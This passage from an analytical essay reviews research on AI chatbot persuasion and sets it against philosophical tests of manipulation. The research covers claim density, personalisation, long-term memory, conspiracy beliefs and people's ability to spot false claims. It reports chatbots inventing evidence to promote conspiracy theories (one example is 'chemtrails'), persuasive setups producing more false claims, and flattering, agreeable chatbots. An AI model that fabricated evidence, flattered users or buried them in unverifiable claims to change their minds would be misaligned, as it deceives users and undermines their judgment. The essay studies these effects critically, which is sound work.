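The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. People rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. This fits the idea that the AI's advantage came mostly from information.

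However, the test changed the speed of the replies, their length and the number of claims together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the claims. A long reply that arrives instantly might also persuade people by giving them less chance to think of objections. A better test would vary only the number of claims and keep length and speed fixed.

The coached debaters' results also fit poorly with the claim-density account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made between four and five claims afterwards. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen or explained their claims better.

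Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, covering both human and AI persuaders. A line fitted to the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the human conditions alone and the AI conditions alone, so the pattern is not just a by-product of some other difference between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

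The 89% describes differences between group averages. It does not apply to any one person's change of mind, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. The correlation also cannot show that the claims caused the persuasion. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, and debaters who made more may also have known more about the topic or thought faster. With only 13 conditions, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

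Claim density may also affect people's actions less than their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

If the number of claims does matter, it could be because each claim adds a little to the case. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Or a chatbot that makes more claims might be more likely to include one that appeals to the particular listener. Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

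### Why the findings on personalisation conflict

The last explanation would also help account for how little personalisation adds. Suppose a chatbot could use two arguments against rent control, one about the supply of flats and one about fairness to small landlords. Half of tenants would move 10 points after hearing the first argument and 4 after hearing the second, and the other half would do the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument would move them by 7 points on average, while choosing the right one for each tenant would move them by 10. But a chatbot that gave every tenant both arguments might get close to 10 points without knowing anything about them. And if the first argument worked best on everybody, personal information would not help.

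Differences in reply length could explain part of the conflict between the studies. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered more. The chatbots in the large British experiments could write much more. None of these experiments varied both reply length and the amount of personal information, so this explanation remains a guess.

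A small study from November 2026 also found a benefit from personalisation with very short replies. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets, writing at most two sentences at a time. In some conversations it received readings of their heart rate and pupil size, but they were not told this until halfway through the study. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them. However, the chatbot with the readings also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, which may have contributed to the difference. With so few people, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

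Another reason personalisation seems to add little is that an "unpersonalised" chatbot can still respond to what the person writes. If the tenant says in her second message that she worries about finding a flat, the chatbot can address that worry even without a file on her. The British experiments therefore measured the effect of adding personal information to a conversation in which the chatbot could already adapt to the person.

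Some studies also lack the comparison needed to measure the effect of personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gives two examples. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy in an initial analysis, but a further experiment with an unpersonalised comparison group found no significant difference. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, but every persuasive conversation was personalised, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from personalisation.

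In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, personalisation made a chatbot less persuasive. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and the chatbot argued that the experts were exaggerating. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

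The plain chatbot lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either the personal explanations or the warm tone reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both, the effect was about as large as the plain version's. Yazan and colleagues suggest that analogies to someone's job may have diluted the arguments, or made the attempt to persuade more obvious. Neither change detectably affected people's decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot.

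This experiment tested only one, rather clumsy, use of personal information. The chatbot said it was drawing on the person's background, then presented the same arguments as before. A persuader who knew the tenant well would more likely choose a different argument without mentioning the tenant's background. Because the city was invented, people also had nothing personal to lose, so a personal argument had little to appeal to.

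### What months of conversation might add

Most of these experiments used information that fits on a short form. As Yazan and colleagues report, the psychologists Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or party should not help unless that trait matters to them, and that personality or moral values would be more useful. A chatbot with a long memory could have even more useful information, such as the tenant's money worries, her disputes with her landlord and which arguments have changed her mind before.

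The closest test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third group's had no personal information. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, by about the same amount whether or not it was personalised.

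On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. They may have found the chatbot intrusive. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, only instructions on how to personalise, so the instructions may have caused the difference. The group with the survey profile largely caught up over the following days.

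Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. By the researchers' count, the amount of personal information people shared grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier sessions, though these people did not report being more open. If this continued over months, memory could help a chatbot gather more of the information it needs for personalisation.

However, the study provides little evidence about persuasion, because the chatbot was giving advice and wasn't arguing for a position. Even on the last day, it had only four earlier conversations to draw on.

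Researchers are already designing systems that would use much longer memories to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that organises years of conversations with each "persona" it tries to persuade. The system stores what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the persona is, which strategies have worked and what the persona has conceded. On *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their persuasion to a particular client, models did significantly better when they had the client's full profile. But another model judged the conversations, and its judgements may not match how persuasive people would find them.

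None of these studies tested whether a chatbot told to change a real person's mind is more persuasive with a memory of months of their conversations than without it. Even that comparison could miss part of the effect of long use. In the DeepMind study, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and see it as more competent whether or not it knew anything about them. If this made them easier to persuade, a chatbot without memory would also become more persuasive, and the effect would show up only in a comparison between new and long-standing users.

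## Can people judge the arguments a chatbot gives them?

Chatbots persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of information, so it matters whether the information is true and whether they can tell. In the experiments so far, people were poor at noticing a chatbot's false claims. But they responded to good evidence, and they resisted bad advice better when they already knew something about the question.

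### True claims and false ones

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that chatbots made in political conversations. An AI model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

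Most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all instructions, this version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive version from August 2024. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points but hardly affected their persuasiveness.

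The researchers also looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personalisation. With those combinations, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive chatbots therefore made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

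Perhaps false claims are especially persuasive, or perhaps a model that has to produce a lot of claims runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, so a false claim seems to have been about as persuasive as a true one.

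In the 2026 comparison with human experts, people noticed little of the inaccuracy in what they were told. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.05 between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Differences in accuracy therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings (0.05 squared). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

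The question was about lying, and some people may have thought their partner was wrong but not dishonest. Mistakes in the automated fact-checking would also weaken the correlation. These problems could hide a modest ability to spot false claims, but probably not a strong one.

### How long would checking take?

The AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. If the tenant needed one minute to look up each claim, checking them all would take 37 minutes, more than two and a half times as long as the conversation. A claim such as "rents rose faster after the cap than before it" would probably take longer than a minute, because she would have to find figures for both periods and make sure they were comparable.

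She could check only a few of the claims. Suppose seven of the 37 are false, about the same share as in the 2025 experiments. If she picks five at random, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false claim. She would then know to be careful with this chatbot, but not which of the other 32 claims to reject. If all five were true, she might trust the chatbot more.

When a politician makes a false claim on television, opponents and journalists can check it on everyone's behalf. Nobody else sees what a chatbot tells a user, and the chatbot may word the same claim differently for someone else. Checking each claim also can't reveal what the chatbot left out.

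### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether counterarguments would change the minds of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Such believers are a standard example of people who ignore evidence. Each person described the theory, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to it about something else.

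In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, and 27% of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief was 12.3 points. The effect had not detectably faded two months later. It was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. This fits what the psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus, that information alone is unlikely to have a large effect on a belief that ties someone to a community.

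These results would be poor evidence of good judgment if people had given in to pressure or deferred to a machine. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that varied how the conversations worked. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. It had no effect when it was instructed to persuade without giving counterevidence. Belief also fell more among people with a more open-minded style of thinking.

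Deference to machines does not seem to explain the effect either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, report that the method worked even within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, though the effect was smaller.

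These findings suggest that people were responding to evidence, or at least to what looked like evidence. To find out which, researchers needed to test a chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theories.

### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers allowed the chatbots to make things up in every row except the third.

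| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, chatbots that could lie raised belief about as much as they lowered it. A seventh chatbot, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

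In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the other chatbot's arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), and considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. One person's confidence that the government sprayed "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

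Arguing for the truth did have some advantages, however. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by almost two-thirds, while arguing against one worked about as well as before.

This last result is compatible with the finding that false claims persuade as well as true ones, because a chatbot needs more false claims to defend a false conclusion. Someone arguing about rent control can find plenty of accurate evidence for either side, but someone arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals cannot.

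Even so, accurate claims can mislead. In about 15% of its conversations, the chatbot limited to accurate claims didn't try to argue for the theory, and often argued against it. In the rest, it was still 64% as persuasive as the standard model. One way it did this was to stress suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them. A fact-checker checking each sentence of such an argument might find nothing wrong.

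Corrections worked well. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. The belief of the person worried about chemtrails fell from 99% to 10%.

Costello and colleagues see this as encouraging, and it does show that people had not become attached to their new beliefs. But the correction always came last, so some people may just have believed whichever chatbot they talked to most recently. Learning that the first chatbot had lied also gave them a good reason to change their minds. Presenting the rebuttal before the misleading case would help to separate these explanations.

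### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of mind can't be marked as better or worse. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by using a quiz. Its ten two-choice questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers and could not search the web. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might not be helpful.

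People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The table gives the figures for those with a partner.

| Partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the rise was 8.3 points and the fall was 17.5.

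Claude was about twice as good at correcting people's mistakes as at causing new ones, when each effect is measured against the number of answers it could have changed. People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and good advice from Claude removed about two-fifths of these errors (12.2 out of 29.8 percentage points). They got about 70% right, and bad advice spoiled about a fifth of these (15.1 out of 70.2). The most likely reason for the difference is that many of those who would have answered correctly knew the answer, which made them harder to mislead. Bad advice still changed overall accuracy slightly more than good advice did, because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

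Quiz-takers also became warier during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this gap shrank by about one point per question. It shrank mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues found that quiz-takers followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise). They showed no similar change with human partners. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people who notice a chatbot's mistakes may be more sceptical to begin with. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to distrust a chatbot if they know enough to notice its mistakes, which the tenant asking about the supply of flats may not.

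### Do the usual warning signs work?

Psychologists use the term *epistemic vigilance* for people's ability to judge how far to trust what others tell them. Hugo Mercier thinks people are good at this. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says people accept new information when it comes with good arguments or from a source they have reason to trust, and are otherwise cautious. He rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and slowly learned to be suspicious, and thinks that, if anything, people are too hard to influence.

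McKenna infers from this that AI may never be much more persuasive than humans. The 2026 experiments count against that prediction, at least for conversations that people are paid to have. The small effects of everyday chatbot use fit Mercier's view better, though lack of attention could explain them too.

People's willingness to post in public also suggests vigilance. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. After Claude argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief had risen by 23. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake.

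*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's view of human speakers but denies that it extends to chatbots. People judge a speaker partly by signs such as fluency and confidence, which carry some information among humans because a confident speaker who keeps being wrong loses people's trust. A developer can train a model to sound the way readers like without exposing it to any such loss of trust. A listener's normal vigilance may therefore give the wrong result.

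People can have trouble telling whose interests a chatbot's argument serves. If a landlord tells his tenant that rent control is harmful, she can take into account what he stands to gain. A chatbot that tells her the same thing has no financial interest of its own, but she can't see whether a landlords' association wrote its instructions.

People can become harder to persuade when they are told that a chatbot may be biased against their political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change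 in their beliefs by 28%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

However, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the mainstream view among economists. If that view is correct, the warning made people reject good information. It alerted them to the speaker's possible bias but didn't help them judge whether these particular claims were true. People who got no warning had no reason to be suspicious, and they would have been just as unsuspecting if the chatbot had been lying.

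Knowing that the speaker is an AI can have a similar effect. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a human, although the chatbot had the same instructions. People regarded the supposed human as more neutral. The comparison is not entirely fair because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and these may have been the more suspicious participants. However, the researchers found few differences between the people they excluded and those they kept.

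Reputation is a weaker guide for chatbots than for people. A neighbour who invents statistics will eventually become known for it. AI companies also have reputations to protect, but the same model can give a careful answer in one conversation and a slanted one in the next because different deployers wrote the instructions. The quiz-takers who caught Claude out judged it by its record over ten questions. The tenant has little to go on if she is using the landlords' chatbot for the first time. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues more generally that the strategies people use to assess familiar sources aren't enough to tell them when to believe a chatbot.

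Apparent effort is perhaps the least reliable sign of expertise. A person who makes a detailed argument full of figures has probably spent time on the subject, as the debaters did with their eight hours of research. A chatbot can produce the same amount of detail in seconds for any position, so people who take detail as a sign of expertise will overrate the chatbot.

Confident wording may also mislead people, but the evidence is mixed. In the quiz, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, and people were more likely to follow partners who used them. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the AI used fewer such words than the humans but was still more persuasive.

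### Capacity, time and information

People may accept a false claim because they can't weigh evidence, because they had no time to think, or because they had no way of finding out that the claim was false. The experiments suggest that for most adults, the main problems are a lack of time and information. People who had accepted a chatbot's false claims usually changed their minds once they saw a rebuttal, and quiz-takers were harder to mislead when they seemed to know the answer.

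Suppose the landlords' chatbot tells the tenant that a rent cap in another city reduced the number of flats on offer by 15%. She can understand why this would matter to someone who has to move in spring, and she can ask whether her own city is similar. But she can't tell by reasoning alone whether the chatbot invented the figure. She would have to look it up or ask someone who knows.

It is less clear whether the AI's instant replies persuade people by leaving them little time to object. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. Opinions people form without much thought tend not to last, so the AI's effects should have faded faster if they had depended on giving people little time to object.

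A better test would give people the transcript of a misleading conversation and let them spend an hour checking it with a search engine. If most of them still accepted the false claims, it would be much harder to blame a lack of time or information. The quiz could not test this because its rules banned searching.

Some people are less able to judge what they hear because they are young, in crisis or experiencing a delusion. These experiments provide very little evidence about them, because the studies recruited adults and did not set out to study people in crisis. In the conspiracy experiments, age made no reliable difference to how much adults changed their beliefs, but this result can't be extended to children. Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor of belief change, and people who trusted it more changed their beliefs more in both directions.

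For people with delusions, the most relevant evidence is about chatbots that agree too readily. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* cites a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred an agreeable chatbot and trusted it more, and short conversations with it made their views more extreme and more certain. In another 2025 study, by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable chatbots led people to rely more on the chatbot and less on other people. Both effects would be especially harmful to someone starting to develop a delusion, because the chatbot would strengthen the belief while they turned less often to people who might question it. Neither study shows that chatbots cause delusions. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they misled straight afterwards, but someone using a chatbot alone at home may not get a correction.

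## When does persuasion fail to respect a person's judgment?

Most people would agree that a chatbot wrongs the tenant if it invents a figure about empty flats to change her mind. It is less clear whether it wrongs her by flattering her, choosing which true facts to mention, or giving her more facts than she can check. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests for telling manipulation from fair persuasion. The tests mostly give the same result for lies, but different results for some of the methods a chatbot is most likely to use.

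### Four tests of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. People can usually allow for influences they know about. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns commission can discount his praise for the expensive sofa. She can't discount an influence that is hidden from her, which is why people feel "played" when they discover one.

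This test works well for the case of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so customers will take more of it. Most customers won't notice, and the arrangement relies on their habit of taking what they see first. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified by its health benefits. A nutrition label has the same purpose but isn't manipulative, because it works by getting people to think.

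The test works less well for open emotional pressure. In an example from *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015), a father urges his adult son to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising him and adding that he may not live much longer. The son can see exactly what his father is doing and may still give in. Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases have usually tried and failed to hide their strategy, and so have only attempted manipulation. But the father may not have tried to hide anything, and his guilt trip can still work. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Klenk also rejects the idea that manipulation has to be covert.

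Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, whether or not it is secret. Subliminal advertising, which shows images too briefly for people to notice, is clearly manipulative, a road sign warning of deer is clearly not, and a vivid presentation about the advantages of a mortgage falls somewhere in between. The father's appeal can count as manipulative on this test if it works through guilt and gives his son little to think about.

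People make some judgments automatically and are right to do so, such as whether they like a food or find someone attractive. A friend who uses disgusting pictures to put someone off a favourite dish may be manipulating him, even though there was no reflection to bypass. Sunstein concedes that such cases complicate his definition of manipulation, and Barnhill (2016) discusses them in a commentary that questions it. In his later book *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

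A third test is whether the persuasion leads the person into a mistake. Mitchell and Douglas report that the philosopher Robert Noggle holds that manipulation always does this, by getting someone to adopt an inappropriate mental state, such as a false belief or a groundless fear, or to give a reason more or less weight than it deserves. This explains what is wrong with misleading someone without lying. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him truthfully that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this would be good evidence that the shop is open if Daphne didn't know it was closed.

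But manipulation can lead people to the right conclusion. Suppose someone shows a smoker a film containing subliminal images of damaged lungs, and he decides to quit. His new fear of smoking is appropriate, so it is not obvious that he has made a mistake, even though the film bypassed his judgment. The test is also hard to use in politics. Judging whether the tenant gives too much weight to the supply of flats requires knowing how much weight it deserves, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

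El-Sayed and colleagues wrote their test specifically for AI. It classes a chatbot's reply as manipulative if the reply is likely to change what the user thinks or does by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the user's decision-making as a result. The test doesn't require intent, so it can cover a chatbot that learned in training to frighten people into agreeing. It also lists things developers can look for in a transcript, such as fearmongering or making someone doubt their own grasp of reality.

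However, mental shortcuts are often sensible. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that simple rules based on experience can lead to better decisions under uncertainty than long analysis. If the chatbot truthfully tells the tenant that most economists are sceptical of rent control, it encourages her to rely on experts instead of working through the evidence, which is a reasonable shortcut for most people. The requirement that the reply also damage her decision-making can exclude this case. But then the classification depends mostly on that requirement, which leaves open what counts as damage.

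### Is honest argument always acceptable?

All four tests allow rational persuasion, or persuasion by reasons alone, which appeals to a person's ability to reason and leaves the decision to her. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a summary of what has been the standard view in medical ethics, that "rational persuasion is always permissible". They think the process does no harm in itself, though they accept that it can have bad results. For example, good reasons might persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

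Tsai (2014) disagrees, arguing in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of that person's ability to decide well, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of Bertha, who has just learned that she is pregnant and does not know whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance, presents strong arguments for one option before Bertha has had time to think.

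Although Alice says nothing false and Bertha is free to ignore her, Bertha has lost the chance to work through the question on her own first. A teacher may hold back an opinion about a philosophical idea to give students that chance. Mitchell and Douglas add that it can be even more disrespectful to argue with Bertha after she has decided, because this implies that she chose badly. They claim only that such persuasion is wrong other things being equal, so a close friend who knows that Bertha tends to make a certain kind of mistake might be right to speak up.

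*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's conclusion but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. This matters for chatbots because the user usually starts the conversation. If Bertha asks a chatbot what it thinks she should do, it isn't acting against her will by answering. On Tsai's view, she might still lose something by hearing the answer too early.

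Tsai's conditions don't fit the landlords' association well. The association wants the tenant on its side and has no particular doubts about her ability to decide, so if it wrongs her, paternalism is not the reason. The conditions would better fit a developer that expected people to choose badly without help and so trained its chatbot to argue for healthier food or safer investments whenever the subject came up.

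In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) makes a related argument about choices that change who a person becomes. Having a child or going to university can teach people things they could not learn otherwise and alter what they value most. Suppose Adam is deciding whether to have a child, and his brother Charlie, already a father, considers talking him out of it. Charlie cannot know that Adam would be unhappy as a parent, because people respond to parenthood differently. He also cannot settle the matter by appealing to Adam's interests, because Adam may want different things after the child is born.

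Akhlaghi concludes that Adam has a moral right to decide for himself whether to find out who he would become. Others may interfere only when something outweighs this right, as when someone wants to find out what going on a killing spree is like. The right matters more the more a choice is likely to change a person, so it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's first cheeseburger than with a decision to go to university.

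Charlie could violate this right with rational argument alone. He might press his case too early or too forcefully, or speak as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. In Akhlaghi's view, Charlie would then respect Adam's ability to reason but not his authority over his own life.

*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) objects that this account handles uncertainty no better than its rivals. This does seem to be a problem, because Charlie may need to estimate how badly parenthood could go for Adam to judge whether something outweighs Adam's right, and Akhlaghi thinks Charlie can't know that. The point about false authority is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on a new right. A chatbot that tells someone how she will feel as a mother is claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

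Few political arguments involve choices of this kind. The tenant will be much the same person whatever she decides about rent control. The argument is more relevant when people ask a chatbot whether to have a child, leave a marriage or give up their religion.

The main reply to both philosophers is that it is more disrespectful to treat adults as unable to hear an argument. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, assumes that offering people reasons on moral questions is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. Tsai's conditions can even apply to silence. If Alice keeps quiet because she thinks Bertha could not cope with a good argument, she too acts out of distrust, and Bertha might be insulted to learn of it. Telling Bertha the argument also leaves her free to consider it or ignore it, a choice she doesn't have if nobody tells her.

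This is a strong reply to anyone who would withhold arguments from people who ask for them. It is weaker against Tsai, whose objection is mainly about when and how people offer reasons. Alice could tell Bertha that she has a view and will share it if Bertha wants to hear it. Mitchell and Douglas likewise think her advice is more likely to be appropriate if she offers it as a suggestion and makes clear that the choice is Bertha's. A chatbot could easily do the same.

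### Applying the tests to a chatbot

Suppose the landlords' association runs the chatbot and wants the tenant to oppose rent control, but everything the chatbot tells her about housing is true. The table shows which of four methods would probably count as manipulation under each test.

| Method | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Induced mistake | Exploited bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery before the argument | Yes | Yes, if it makes her less critical | Yes, if she trusts the chatbot too much | Yes |
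| One-sided facts she did not ask for | Yes | Probably | Yes, if she thinks she has heard both sides | Yes |
| More claims than she can assess | Probably not | Probably | Only if she is impressed by the number | Unclear |
| Argument chosen from her profile | Only if it exploits a weakness | No | Usually not | Only if it exploits a weakness |

**Flattery.** The chatbot might spend several weeks telling the tenant how well she understands housing before it starts to argue. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which praise from a computer sometimes made people think better of the interaction. They consider building trust only moderately risky, because trust also makes people more willing to listen to good arguments. But they think AI systems have no feelings or bonds with people, so a chatbot that seems fond of the tenant may deceive her even if its arguments are sound.

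Companion chatbots were an early source of this worry. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) pointed to users of the companion app Replika, who quickly became comfortable sharing intimate details. One user described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". Burtell and Woodside imagined a companion that asks its user what she thought of a political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates.

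The tests' results differ more when nobody plans the flattery. A developer may train a chatbot on the replies that users like best and end up with one that praises everyone. Nobody then intends to influence the tenant's views on housing, so the hidden-influence test doesn't apply, but the exploited-bias test still can. But flattery may not work very well. In the experiment about an invented flood barrier, adding praise and emojis to a plain chatbot's messages made it less persuasive.

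**One-sided facts.** *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Sunstein sees a similar difficulty with labels on genetically modified food. Such a label is accurate, but it could lead shoppers to worry about something that makes no real difference, and he thinks it would not be unreasonable to call that manipulation.

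Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, uses a rule of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how true statements can mislead. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks the way to the station and a passer-by correctly says it is at the end of the next road, but doesn't mention that the road is one-way and cars can't reach the station from there. The driver will assume the passer-by would have mentioned any such problem.

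The tenant's request also matters for this reason. She will expect both sides if she asks how rent control works, but not if she asks for the strongest case against it, so nobody could tell whether a reply misled her without knowing what she asked.

Persuasion can fail to respect a person's judgment by making too many claims. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI made about 37 claims in 14 minutes. Even if all of them had been true, few listeners could have considered each one properly. The chatbot hides nothing by doing this, and each claim may be a real reason. Under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, rational persuasion requires the listener to recognise only some of the reasons she hears, so the tenant could take in five of the 37 claims and still count as rationally persuaded.

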